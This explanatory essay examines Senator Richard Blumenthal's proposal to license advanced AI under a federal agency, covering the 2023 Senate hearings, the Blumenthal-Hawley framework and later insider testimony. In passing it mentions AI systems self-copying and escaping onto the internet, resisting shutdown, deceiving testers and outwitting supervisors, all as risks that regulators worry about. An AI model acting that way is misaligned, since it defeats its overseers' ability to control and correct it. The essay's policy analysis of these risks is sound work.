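# Richard Blumenthal's case for licensing advanced AI and creating a federal agency to oversee it

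## What Blumenthal argued in the Senate hearings of 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic US senator for Connecticut, has argued since 2023 that companies should need federal approval before they release the most capable AI models, that an expert public body should decide whether to grant it, and that the law should require developers to test their models and disclose the risks they find. He developed the case in three Senate hearings between May and September 2023. With Josh Hawley, a Republican senator for Missouri, he turned it into a one-page framework that September and a bill two years later.

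In this debate, a licence is permission that a company must have before doing something, such as releasing a model, and that a public body can refuse or withdraw. The models are mainly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which in the spring of 2023 were OpenAI's GPT-4 and its nearest rivals. An independent agency is a federal body that Congress creates outside the cabinet departments, traditionally with commissioners on fixed terms, so that it can build expertise under less White House control. In 2023, senators cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, as their example.

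Blumenthal had been a federal prosecutor and then Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years before he entered the Senate in 2011. In 2023 he chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Hawley, also a former state attorney general, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

A subcommittee can call witnesses, question them under oath and develop proposals, but it cannot make law or create or fund an agency. A bill normally has to pass the full committee and both chambers of Congress and be signed by the president. Blumenthal's statements as chair are therefore good evidence of his reasons and how they shifted over four months, but much weaker evidence of what he would enact, since a senator can call for an agency in a speech without settling its budget, its powers or which models it would cover.

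### May: ten new agencies

The hearing of 16 May opened with a recording of a cloned version of Blumenthal's voice. Software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had written the words. According to the May volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal wanted the law to make companies test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He suggested public scorecards for accuracy, and pointed to a test of face recognition software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, already ran. He also wanted restrictions or bans where the risk was extreme, and liability for companies whose products did harm. These requests were modest compared with his later ones, and he did not mention a licence or an agency in his opening statement.

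The ideas of licensing and a federal agency came from witnesses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new agency that would license any project above a certain capability level and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, for instance of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and outside auditors would check the results. Altman said the easiest way to set the threshold was by the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred to set it by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

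Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI, also wanted an agency, at cabinet level. He modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The developer would have to show outside scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before it reached, say, 100 million people, and the agency could recall it after release.

When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, on whether AI needed its own agency, she answered "I don't think so." She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, and did not want to delay action on present harms when existing regulators already had authority in their own fields. But when Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, she agreed. Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she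 could envision a need for a nimble, specialised agency, and she said "Oh, absolutely."

Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that a rule requiring labels on AI-generated images does not need a licensing scheme. Altman agreed, and said the licence was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of tasks, rather than for what models could do in 2023. His concession is awkward for Blumenthal because the harms Blumenthal listed that morning included voice cloning, impersonation fraud and housing discrimination, which were already happening and which narrower rules could address.

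Blumenthal warned the witnesses that Congress could "create 10 new agencies", but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them." He added, "For every success story in Government regulation, you can think of five failures," and said this was true of agencies including the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Hawley had a different worry, that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they oversee (regulatory capture). He asked why people who suffer harm shouldn't be allowed to sue. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that the law has gaps, for example on mass-produced misinformation. Blumenthal treated the two remedies as compatible. In July he granted that agencies "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate" and offered private lawsuits as a check on this capture.

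### July: an agency that also does research

By the second hearing, on 25 July, Blumenthal had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", as he says in the July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He wanted the agency to invest in research on countermeasures as well as write and enforce rules, so that the government would have some defence against a system that resists shutdown or starts a nuclear exchange over an attack that never happened.

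Blumenthal now listed a licensing regime for companies in "high-risk" AI development among the rules with bipartisan support, along with independent testing and limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare. The full text, which his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, shows that he preferred testing by the new body to testing by private auditors. He cared less about the body's name than about "its real enforcement power and the resources invested in it". He still worried about the feeble agency he had warned of in May, and now treated adequate power and resources as a condition.

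All three witnesses gave Blumenthal reasons to act quickly, but not all of them gave him reasons to create a new agency. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a six-month study with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the study found that AI tools could already fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them within two to three years. He named 2025 and 2026 as the dates to plan for, with some chance of 2024.

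This forecast of what models would be able to do came from a company that builds them and has its own knowledge and interests. Amodei wanted new models to pass a set of safety tests before release, but he was "very agnostic" on whether a new agency or an existing one should run them, so long as it happened fast. He also doubted that the tests were ready, and said the whole system would be "a rubber stamp" without better ways to measure danger.

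Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of modern AI research, was the most worried about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. He thought human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away. He calculated that the right regulation and liability might cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He did not show the calculation at the hearing, and the figure is best read as an expert's guess. He did not think regulation would bring the risk to zero, because some people will ignore any rule, so he argued for the research on countermeasures that Blumenthal wanted. He argued separately for an agency because legislators could not write down in 2023 the protections that people would need three years later, and somebody would have to be able to revise the rules.

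Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, most directly addressed the problem of a regulator with fewer resources than the companies it oversees. He said that start-ups working on general AI were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and that no government agency would ever match it. He proposed compulsory recalls. If a system broke a rule, for instance by helping terrorists build a biological weapon, the company would have to take it off the market until it could demonstrate that this would never happen again. A company that did not understand its own system could not meet that test and might go out of business, so it would have to spend its own money on understanding the system first. The agency would then need enough expertise to judge the company's proof, which takes less work than producing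 it.

Blumenthal liked the idea of recalling AI models but had seen recalls fail. As attorney general he had watched consumers ignore them, and he wanted "a cop on the AI beat" to enforce this kind. The comparison with consumer goods is a little off, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone at once, which no carmaker can do. A model that people have already downloaded is harder to recall. Amodei explained that once a developer releases a model in that way, it can no longer monitor use, cut off a user or change the model's behaviour. Blumenthal knew the danger, and mentioned people who had adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual material without the subjects' consent. For models of this kind, a check before release can prevent harm that a later recall could not, and this is probably the best argument for a licence to come out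 of the July hearing.

### September: why existing law is not enough

On 12 September, days after he and Hawley published their framework, Blumenthal responded to colleagues who thought the country already had enough laws. In the September volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he argues that nobody thinks regulating airline and drug safety removes the need for rules on cars and medical devices, and that a ban on discrimination at work does not remove the need for one in voting.

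This argument answers the claim that general laws against unfair and deceptive conduct cover everything. It is weaker than it sounds as a case for a new agency, because when Congress wrote specific rules for medical devices, it gave them to the FDA, which already oversaw drugs.

AI also differs from cars because it is used inside products that other agencies already regulate. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, told the hearing that many uses of AI fall under the existing laws of the sectors concerned. Those laws tend not to cover a general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use. Hirono raised this problem in May, when she told Montgomery that the same tool can produce a joke or an election fraud. The biological risk Amodei described is also likely to be missed, since a regulator of drugs or cars has no particular reason to examine a chatbot for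 it. The case for a licence is strongest for the models and risks that existing laws miss, which are only part of AI.

Blumenthal hoped for a law by the end of 2023, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, but Congress did not pass one. He also admitted that the framework did not directly address the loss of huge numbers of jobs, which in May he had called his biggest nightmare.

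### Does safety help innovation?

At all three hearings Blumenthal denied that safety and innovation conflict. In May he said that "accountability is not a burden" and that safeguards can let the country move ahead while keeping the public's trust. He never set out his reasoning in one place, but the steps are clear enough. Enforceable rules give people and businesses grounds to trust AI, and if they trust it they will use it, which rewards the companies that build it. If Congress waits, the harms will accumulate and become harder to undo, as they did with social media.

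Russell gave the best evidence for the link between rules and trust. He said stock markets would collapse if companies could make up their quarterly figures, so a whole structure of accountants and audits has grown up to prevent this. Regulation also made the credit card market work better when Congress required companies to print their interest rates and fees prominently, because the companies then had to compete on those terms.

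But rules can also produce unearned trust. Marcus warned in May of a regulator that resembles "greenwashing", which appears to act but does nothing. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the September hearing that industry turns audits and certifications into box-checking, and that the law should make AI systems "worthy of our trust". Blumenthal sometimes blurred the distinction between earned and unearned trust. When Dally called uncontrollable general AI science fiction, Blumenthal answered that the fear, "fact-based or not", was a reality in people's minds and that trust and confidence mattered. A rule can calm the public without making a model safer, and given what Amodei said about the state of testing, the difference could be large.

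Blumenthal's claim that the use of AI depends on trust has held up less well. By December 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, though no federal law required a licence to release a model, so a lack of licensing was not what held AI back. People had already taken up social media, his favourite cautionary example, in enormous numbers without the safeguards he wanted. A narrower version of his claim may still hold. Hospitals or power companies might hand more work to AI if an outside body had vouched for it, and a serious accident might turn the public against the technology. His opening statements offer no evidence for either possibility.

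Russell defended the claim by saying that there is "no real tradeoff" between safety and innovation, because an AI system that harms people is not good AI. That is true of the finished product, but it leaves out the months a safe model spends waiting for approval and the cost of tests that find nothing. Amodei, who supported mandatory testing, acknowledged important tradeoffs in many areas. His position is more credible, and it is compatible with licensing, because some delay is reasonable if the danger is a large-scale biological attack.

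The argument Blumenthal made most often was that Congress should not repeat with AI its mistake on social media. "Congress failed to meet the moment," he said in May, and the result was predators, toxic content and danger to children. Altman objected that ChatGPT is different because one person uses it alone, although he conceded that its output spreads through social media. But Congress had acted early on the internet, passing Section 230 in 1996. The law shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, and Senator Dick Durbin recalled at the May hearing that its purpose was to give a young industry room to grow. By the senators' own account, Congress's mistake was leaving that shield in place as the harms mounted.

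The lesson supports acting soon, but it also shows that early rules can be bad and that somebody must be able to change them, which is Bengio's argument for an agency. It supports liability at least as directly as licensing. Blumenthal and Hawley evidently thought so, since their first joint AI bill, which they introduced before the July hearing, would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230.

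Altman himself warned that an agency could slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Blumenthal shared this concern enough to reject a pause in AI development, which more than a thousand technologists had recently called for. "The world won't wait," he said. He accepted safeguards but not "a flat stop sign", although licensing would still stop any model that was refused a licence. Marcus offered a distinction that helped Blumenthal's case. Research should continue, but release to hundreds of millions of people could wait for a safety case. Licensing would then delay sales more than research, though sales fund much of the research.

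How much delay the country could accept depends on the size of its lead over China, and the witnesses disagreed about that lead. Russell, who had visited Chinese laboratories a month earlier, thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat and described most Chinese models as inferior copies. Amodei thought that controlling the supply of advanced chips would give the United States "breathing room" to impose strict standards at home. Dally, whose company sells chips abroad and so benefits from this view, told the September hearing that no nation controls a chokepoint in AI development. Russell's description is now out of date, because by late 2026 the best models that anyone could download were Chinese, and they trailed the strongest American systems by months. A lead that short makes a slow licensing process riskier than it looked in 2023. But the lead shrank while the United States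 had no licensing requirement, so going without one does not guarantee that the country will stay ahead.

Blumenthal raised the last objection himself. He said in May that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger" and shut out new competitors. A large company can pay for lawyers, auditors and months of testing that a start-up cannot. Altman proposed putting the burden on OpenAI, Google and the few others at the front, and leaving smaller firms and independent researchers under lighter rules. That protects a start-up only until it tries to catch up with the leaders, when it will at some point cross the threshold for the stricter rules and face costs that the leaders met when they were already rich. Altman expected only a few companies to train frontier models anyway, because of the expense, and saw some benefit in having fewer of them to watch, but the prospect alarmed Booker. Whether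 a licence would make that concentration worse depends on where the threshold is set and what an applicant has to prove, and Blumenthal had proposed neither as of 16 May.

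## The 2023 framework: who would need a licence and what it would require

By September 2023 Blumenthal had begun to say which companies would need a licence and what they would have to do to get one. On 8 September he and Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a single page of principles under five headings, written in ordinary English rather than statutory language. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, reported that Blumenthal called the framework a "milestone" and hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year.

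### Who must register, and on what conditions

The framework, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, would require companies to register with an "independent oversight body" if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" (the senators' example is GPT-4) or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A small firm whose model only matches faces would therefore fall under the same regime as OpenAI.

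To get a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain four programmes. The senators don't define them, but the terms have fairly settled meanings. Risk management means working out in advance what could go wrong and who will deal with it. Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before users get it. Data governance covers where the training data comes from and how the company handles it. Adverse incident reporting means telling the oversight body when a model does harm.

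All four conditions concern how a company runs itself, and none sets a standard for the model. Altman had proposed in May that a model should have to pass specific tests. Under the September wording, a company could run an excellent testing programme, discover that its model gives good instructions for making nerve gas, and still meet every condition. Blumenthal and Hawley surely expected the oversight body to refuse a licence in that case, but they did not specify when it could refuse one, which is the most important omission in the clause.

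The oversight body could audit any company that applied for a licence. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators wanted Congress to consider giving state attorneys general concurrent authority to enforce the same rules. Both senators had been state attorneys general, and in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the 12 September hearing, Blumenthal professes a "deep and abiding affection" for the office's powers. State enforcement could also help if the federal body turned out to be as short of resources as he had feared in May, because 50 state offices could still act, though companies might then face a different interpretation of the same rule in each state.

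The body would also monitor the technology and its economic effects, including those on employment. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators intended as a defence against regulatory capture and the "revolving door", the movement of people between a regulator and the companies it oversees. Such rules can make officials less eager to please a future employer, but they do not help if nobody on the regulator's staff knows how the models work and it has to rely on the companies to explain them. In AI, that dependence may be the more likely route to capture.

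### Disclosure, liability and the rest of the page

Developers would have to give users and business customers essential information, in plain language, about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. Independent researchers would get the data they need to evaluate a model's performance. Users would have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to watermark AI-generated deepfakes or identify them by other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of models, with reports of significant incidents and of failures that cause harm.

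The database would let outsiders check the regulator as well as the companies. If a licensed model kept appearing in the incident reports, anyone could ask why it still had a licence. Blumenthal and Hawley did not say what companies could withhold as trade secrets, or which details of dangerous abilities the regulator should withhold to avoid helping people misuse them.

The framework would let the oversight body enforce the law against AI companies, and let people sue them, when their systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm that courts recognise. Congress would clarify that Section 230 does not protect AI, and would directly prohibit sexually explicit deepfakes of real people made without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference. The framework also calls for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware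 from China, Russia, other adversaries and gross violators of human rights.

Companies that use AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer human review. Consumers would get control over how AI systems use their personal data. The senators also wanted "strict limits" on generative AI for children but did not specify any. The wording was broad enough that Hawley and Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, could both have endorsed it, though they disagreed at the September hearing about who should be allowed to use the company's Bing chatbot. Hawley pressed Smith to stop letting 13-year-olds use it and suggested a minimum age of 18. Smith did not want to cut off an eighth grader who needed help with algebra.

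### One model's path through the regime

A company that wants to train a model better than all its rivals' would first have to find out whether the framework covers it. The framework's only reference point for general-purpose models is GPT-4, and the senators do not say whether they chose it because of the computing power used to train it, because of its abilities, or because it was the best model at the time.

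On 12 September, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Smith whether the law should cover whichever models are the most powerful at a given moment or everything above a fixed threshold. Under the first approach, a dangerous model would no longer be covered once more powerful ones appeared, while a fixed threshold would eventually cover a great many ordinary products. Smith called this one of the critical questions and raised a harder case, in which an academic's open-source model does only four things well and needs fewer chips than GPT-4 but could help someone create the next pandemic virus. A compute threshold, which is based on the number of calculations used in training, would probably not cover that model.

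*Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), a supportive analysis by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, accepts that a bill would need specific criteria. The group wanted the oversight body to adjust its thresholds over time because better algorithms produce more capable AI with the same number of calculations.

The Hartford company would next need to know whether it may start training. The senators wrote that companies "developing" such models must register, and WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) took this to mean that only licensed companies could work on them. Ossoff asked whether the licence would be to train, sell or deploy a model. Smith answered that it would mostly be to deploy one, and compared the process to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifying a new Boeing before an airline can fly it. A company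 might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run begins and ends. Ossoff then asked whether Microsoft would need a licence to put a GPT model into Office, or the model would need one before OpenAI could offer it to Microsoft. Smith thought it was more the latter, so one approval could cover many products.

Smith's answer suited companies, which could go on training whatever they liked. It also makes practical sense, since an inspector cannot test a model that does not exist yet. But a model can be dangerous before its release, because somebody may steal it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the subcommittee a year later that for long periods he and hundreds of colleagues could have stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). The Center for AI Policy wanted the licensing body to examine information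 security too, but under a deployment licence that examination could come after a theft.

The aircraft comparison also works only if regulators know what to test for. Smith said industry standards would have to provide a common foundation, and in 2023 these were only emerging. Blumenthal cited the 737 MAX as an example of airlines worldwide waiting for American approval of a redesign, but it also shows that even mature standards can fail, since the FAA had certified the original design before two of the aircraft crashed.

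The Hartford company applies for a licence after testing its model. Its own tests may be enough, because the framework requires only that developers maintain a testing programme, though Blumenthal had said in July that he preferred testing by the new body. The senators set no deadline for a decision, and Smith worried about a system in which the government would "slow everything down". They also set no standard for refusal, so whether a model is approved could depend on whether the body turns down any model with a serious risk, weighs risks against benefits, as Marcus had proposed, or considers only whether the model is more dangerous than those already on sale.

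The framework provides no appeal if the body refuses a licence. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, would probably fill part of this gap. It requires agencies to handle licence applications within a reasonable time and generally lets rejected applicants challenge the decision in court. But until Congress wrote a standard for granting licences, a judge would have little basis for deciding whether a refusal was justified.

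Suppose instead that the company gets its licence and releases the model with the required disclosures. Two months later it releases an update with new abilities, and the framework does not settle whether the old licence covers it. Then a criminal uses the model to break into a water utility. The company reports the incident, though the senators set no deadline for reporting and did not define which incidents were "significant". The oversight body enters it in the public database and can take enforcement action, and victims can sue. The framework does not mention fines, recalls or withdrawing a licence. The senators probably left out withdrawal by mistake, since Altman's proposal in May had included it and a licensing law without it would be odd.

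The form of the licensing body is also unsettled. The senators call it new and independent but do not say whether it would be a separate agency or an office inside an existing department. Kang (2023), in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*, a New York Times report based on interviews with both men, described "an independent federal office". Blumenthal told the September hearing that the entity could have many names and mentioned Connecticut's Office of Artificial Intelligence. The form matters more than the name because a cabinet secretary could more easily overrule an office in a department than a separate commission. The framework does not mention a budget.

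The one-page framework leaves open the threshold for needing a licence, the timing of the licence and the standard for refusing one. Blumenthal invited people to help fill these gaps, telling the hearing, "We have no pride of authorship." The choices on these three points would largely determine how burdensome a licence would be and what it would prevent, so two senators could support the framework and still want very different laws.

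### Should the government license models at all?

William Dally of NVIDIA would have based the rules on how a model is used. He contrasted a model that determines a medical procedure, where a mistake could harm a patient, with one that controls a building's temperature, where a mistake wastes some power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took a similar position in *EFF's Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written two months before the senators' framework. The group supported rules for automated decisions in employment, housing and criminal justice, and opposed limits on the technology itself.

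That works well when the user is a hospital or an employer, which a regulator can find and inspect, but badly for Smith's virus, because a terrorist would not register what they were using the model for. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would cover both cases by licensing general-purpose models as well as models for high-risk uses, which makes it better than Dally's approach on this point.

Dally had another reason for not regulating the creation of models, which was that most of them, even very large ones, fit on a big USB drive, and people who could not build them in the United States would build them elsewhere. Ossoff wondered how anyone could police a small model on an offline device. Woodrow Hartzog, the Boston University law professor, feared that any attempt to follow models everywhere would take unprecedented surveillance. Smith replied by suggesting that the effort begin with like-minded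 governments and learn from the rules that make banks identify their customers, which have hindered terrorist and criminal finance without stopping all of it.

A licence would have the most force over a company with offices and customers in the United States, before it publishes a model. It would not stop a foreign laboratory from putting a similar model online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that open-source AI carries "no inherent danger" and that closed systems are harder to audit. It is right about audits, because outsiders can examine an open model directly. But the claim about danger is too strong, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. A licensing law could reasonably require more evidence before an open release than before a closed one, but the framework does not distinguish between them.

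Hartzog's main criticism was that the framework did not go far enough. He called audits, transparency and ethical principles "half measures" because, though necessary, they leave the financial incentives behind the harm in place. He wanted companies to owe people duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, and he wanted to ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition and biometric surveillance in public spaces. The senators would license facial recognition, and licensing something that ought not to exist gives it official approval. Hartzog praised the senators for using many different tools, and their provisions on lawsuits partly address his concerns. Smith also thought a licence was insufficient by itself, though indispensable for the riskiest models and uses.

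The Electronic Frontier Foundation predicted that a commission with licensing power would "likely relegate the development of AI to Big Tech". Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, a free-market group's response to the May hearing, calls licensing Altman's "regulatory moat" and warns that start-ups would stay small to avoid the costs. Altman's and Smith's support suggests that their companies expected to cope with a licence. Smith conceded that a licence should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies manage it.

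The Center for AI Policy proposed a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection, which would spare many small firms. A start-up trying to overtake the leaders would gain more from Blumenthal's preference for testing by the public body, if taxpayers paid for it. But more public testing would require more expert staff, and he had doubted from the start that Congress would pay for enough of them.

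Americans for Prosperity also argued that licensing would hold back innovation and help China catch up. Techdirt's *Two Of The Absolute Worst Senators On Tech Policy Team Up* gives a better reason to worry about innovation. It argues that nobody is good at weighing the risks and benefits of a fast-moving technology in advance, so a regulator will often prevent harms that were never likely and lose real benefits. Techdirt preferred to let people experiment and watch what happens. That makes sense where mistakes are small and reversible, which is a reason not to license every high-risk use from the start. But it doesn't suit a model that might help someone start a pandemic, so the objection supports a narrow licence more than no licence.

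Americans for Prosperity also warned that an agency that can refuse licences can use that power to make companies do what the government wants. The group asked whether a conservative search engine's chatbot would ever get a licence. None of the four conditions concerns political views, but an agency could find a pretext for refusal as long as the law doesn't list the permitted grounds. The missing standard is therefore a problem for free speech as well as for safety.

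Finally, the group argued that the government already had the laws and agencies it needed. In April 2023 the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and two other agencies had announced that they would enforce existing law against AI companies. Smith suggested that a central agency would license the most advanced models and riskiest uses, while the FDA would keep approving drugs and learn to assess the AI in them. Blumenthal agreed that existing agencies had rules and wanted the new entity to adapt some of these and add others. That is sensible for frontier models, but for high-risk uses it leaves open what happens when one agency approves a product and the other refuses to license the model inside it.

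CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, was open to a new licensing agency but said that the government would first have to define the safety, responsibility and harm it expected companies to deal with. It offered its work on a database of past AI incidents as a starting point.

### Why no licensing bill followed

Blumenthal and Hawley never turned the licensing clause into a bill. In September 2024, a year after the launch, Blumenthal was still describing a "draft framework" and asking witnesses how to strengthen it, according to Hendrix's transcript. Two witnesses, Saunders and the former Meta employee David Evan Harris, supported it.

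Only the framework's Section 230 provision already existed as a bill. On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). Two days earlier, in a letter published by the think tank R Street (2023), a coalition had told Senate leaders that the bill was too broad and threatened free expression and innovation.

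Explaining why the licence did not get even that far requires some inference, because most of the public record concerns other bills. Senators could certainly draft a licensing bill. Tech Policy Press (2023) reported that Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham had introduced a 158-page bill in July 2023 that included an Office of Licensing for dominant online platforms. But Senator John Kennedy, a Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, told the September hearing that the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed AI bill and would more likely take "baby steps".

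Axios (2024) reported that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's roadmap of May 2024 favoured separate bills over a single package. That approach suited narrow measures such as a ban on election deepfakes, which Hawley had helped introduce on the day of the September hearing. It worked poorly for licensing, which needs a regulator, a budget and enforcement powers together.

Narrow bills struggled too. Cruz opposed a bipartisan, industry-backed bill to authorise the government's AI Safety Institute because he saw it as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. After the November 2024 elections, Senate Republicans left the talks on AI legislation. If Congress would not authorise a research and testing institute that companies wanted, it was very unlikely to require a licence that could keep their products off the market. Blumenthal blamed the industry's "armies of lobbyists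 and lawyers" and said that companies always favour regulation, but not the regulation being proposed. Lobbying may well be part of the explanation, but he gave no example of lobbying against the licensing clause itself.

In 2025 he and Hawley introduced separate bills on personal data and on federal evaluation of advanced AI. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) describes an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, whereas the 2023 framework had proposed a new licensing body. In 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had questioned Smith and Hartzog at the September hearing, proposed in a draft bill that the same department develop licensing requirements for AI, according to the Free State Foundation (2026). The foundation, a free-market think tank, thought the provision might be a problem.

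## Why he thinks voluntary commitments are not enough, and what the record shows

Without a licensing law, safety before release depended largely on developers' promises. Blumenthal has never objected to such promises. In May 2023 he invited AI companies to act without waiting for Congress. In July, days after seven of them made eight safety commitments to the White House, he thanked President Biden for recognising the need to act. According to his office's transcript, he called the commitments "profoundly significant" and, moments later, "unspecific and unenforceable". He said that on some of the most serious issues, the companies had promised only to give the problem attention.

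He also used the commitments to argue for a law. If companies had agreed to security testing and transparency, he reasoned, these goals were "achievable" and would not stifle innovation. The commitments were less than a week old, so they showed that companies were willing to promise tests, but not how well they would carry them out or at what cost. His point is still a fair reply to any company that signs a commitment and then objects when Congress proposes to require the same thing.

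Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) summarise what the companies promised in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies said they would have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), and would share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it) and reward outsiders who found flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

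The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so they left out GPT-4. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Eight more companies, including IBM and NVIDIA, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and no procedure for checking whether companies kept them.

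According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, Stuart Russell's group spent three years negotiating with a large online platform over an unenforceable offer to collaborate on research, and the platform then backed out.

### Accidents that nobody has to report

Blumenthal's most specific complaint, made in July 2023, was that when an AI company has an accident, it has "no obligation to make it known" and there is "no place to report it." He compared this with the FAA's system for reporting accidents and incidents, according to his office's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. When he asked the witnesses whether they would favour a reporting requirement, Yoshua Bengio said "Absolutely" and Dario Amodei thought it made sense.

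American aviation combines mandatory reporting with protected voluntary reporting. An airline must immediately tell the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal investigative agency, about an accident or certain serious incidents. Pilots and air traffic controllers can also send confidential reports of near misses to a NASA-run programme, and the FAA generally does not punish people for honest mistakes reported this way. Voluntary reporting works in aviation, but it operates alongside a legal duty to report, and somebody has the job of reading the reports.

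The case for a reporting duty is arguably stronger in AI than in aviation, because a crashed airliner is hard to hide, while a developer may be the only one who knows that its model deceived a tester or got into a system it should not have. The duty is also harder to write for AI, because people agree on what a crash is but not on which bad behaviour by a model is serious enough to report.

### What former insiders told the subcommittee

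On 17 September 2024 Blumenthal chaired a hearing with four people who had worked at or helped govern OpenAI, Google or Meta. According to Hendrix, Blumenthal recalled that Sam Altman had sat in his office and assured him that there would be safeguards, red teams and "all kinds of guardrails". He wanted to hear how companies had dealt with safety in practice.

Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's non-profit board from 2021 to 2023, said in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that some companies fit their safety work to the launch date, when they should wait to launch until they meet a safety standard. Her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples that were already public. Before the promises to the White House, Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of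 users in India without approval from a safety board that it shared with OpenAI. After the promises, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, and people inside the company worried that it had not fully carried out its safety commitments.

William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years in a less senior role, described the same pressure. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, credited the company with pioneering some tests for dangerous abilities but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He told the senators that OpenAI often gave customers a shipping date before working out how much safety work it could do. The Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control systems that might outwit their supervisors, no longer existed. Its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

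Safety work was also bad for careers at Google, where pay and promotion rewarded people for launching things, according to Margaret Mitchell's *Written Testimony* (2024). Mitchell, who had started the company's Ethical AI team, observed that nobody gets promoted for "the bad headlines that never exist". To turn good practice into something staff could launch, she and her colleagues introduced model cards, which describe what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Model cards are now common across the industry, so voluntary action can spread when it suits the way companies reward their staff.

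David Evan Harris, the bluntest of the four, had worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, on election interference and responsible AI teams that no longer existed. Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, called voluntary self-regulation "a myth" and said that when one company behaves responsibly, a less responsible one takes its place. For example, Facebook showed fewer viral videos in 2018, and TikTok took the opportunity. He also told the hearing about companies that had signed principles against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Stanford researchers had reported in December 2023 that the training data for a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion contained such material. The company responsible for that version took down its copy only a few weeks before the hearing, and other copies were still online.

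Employees who saw a problem had few people to tell. Saunders said OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and that those who refused would lose their equity. Mitchell wanted an agency that worried employees could call for advice. Toner pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the witnesses was legal. Blumenthal called this "a very important point". It extends his 2023 complaint, because employees also had no proper place to report an incident.

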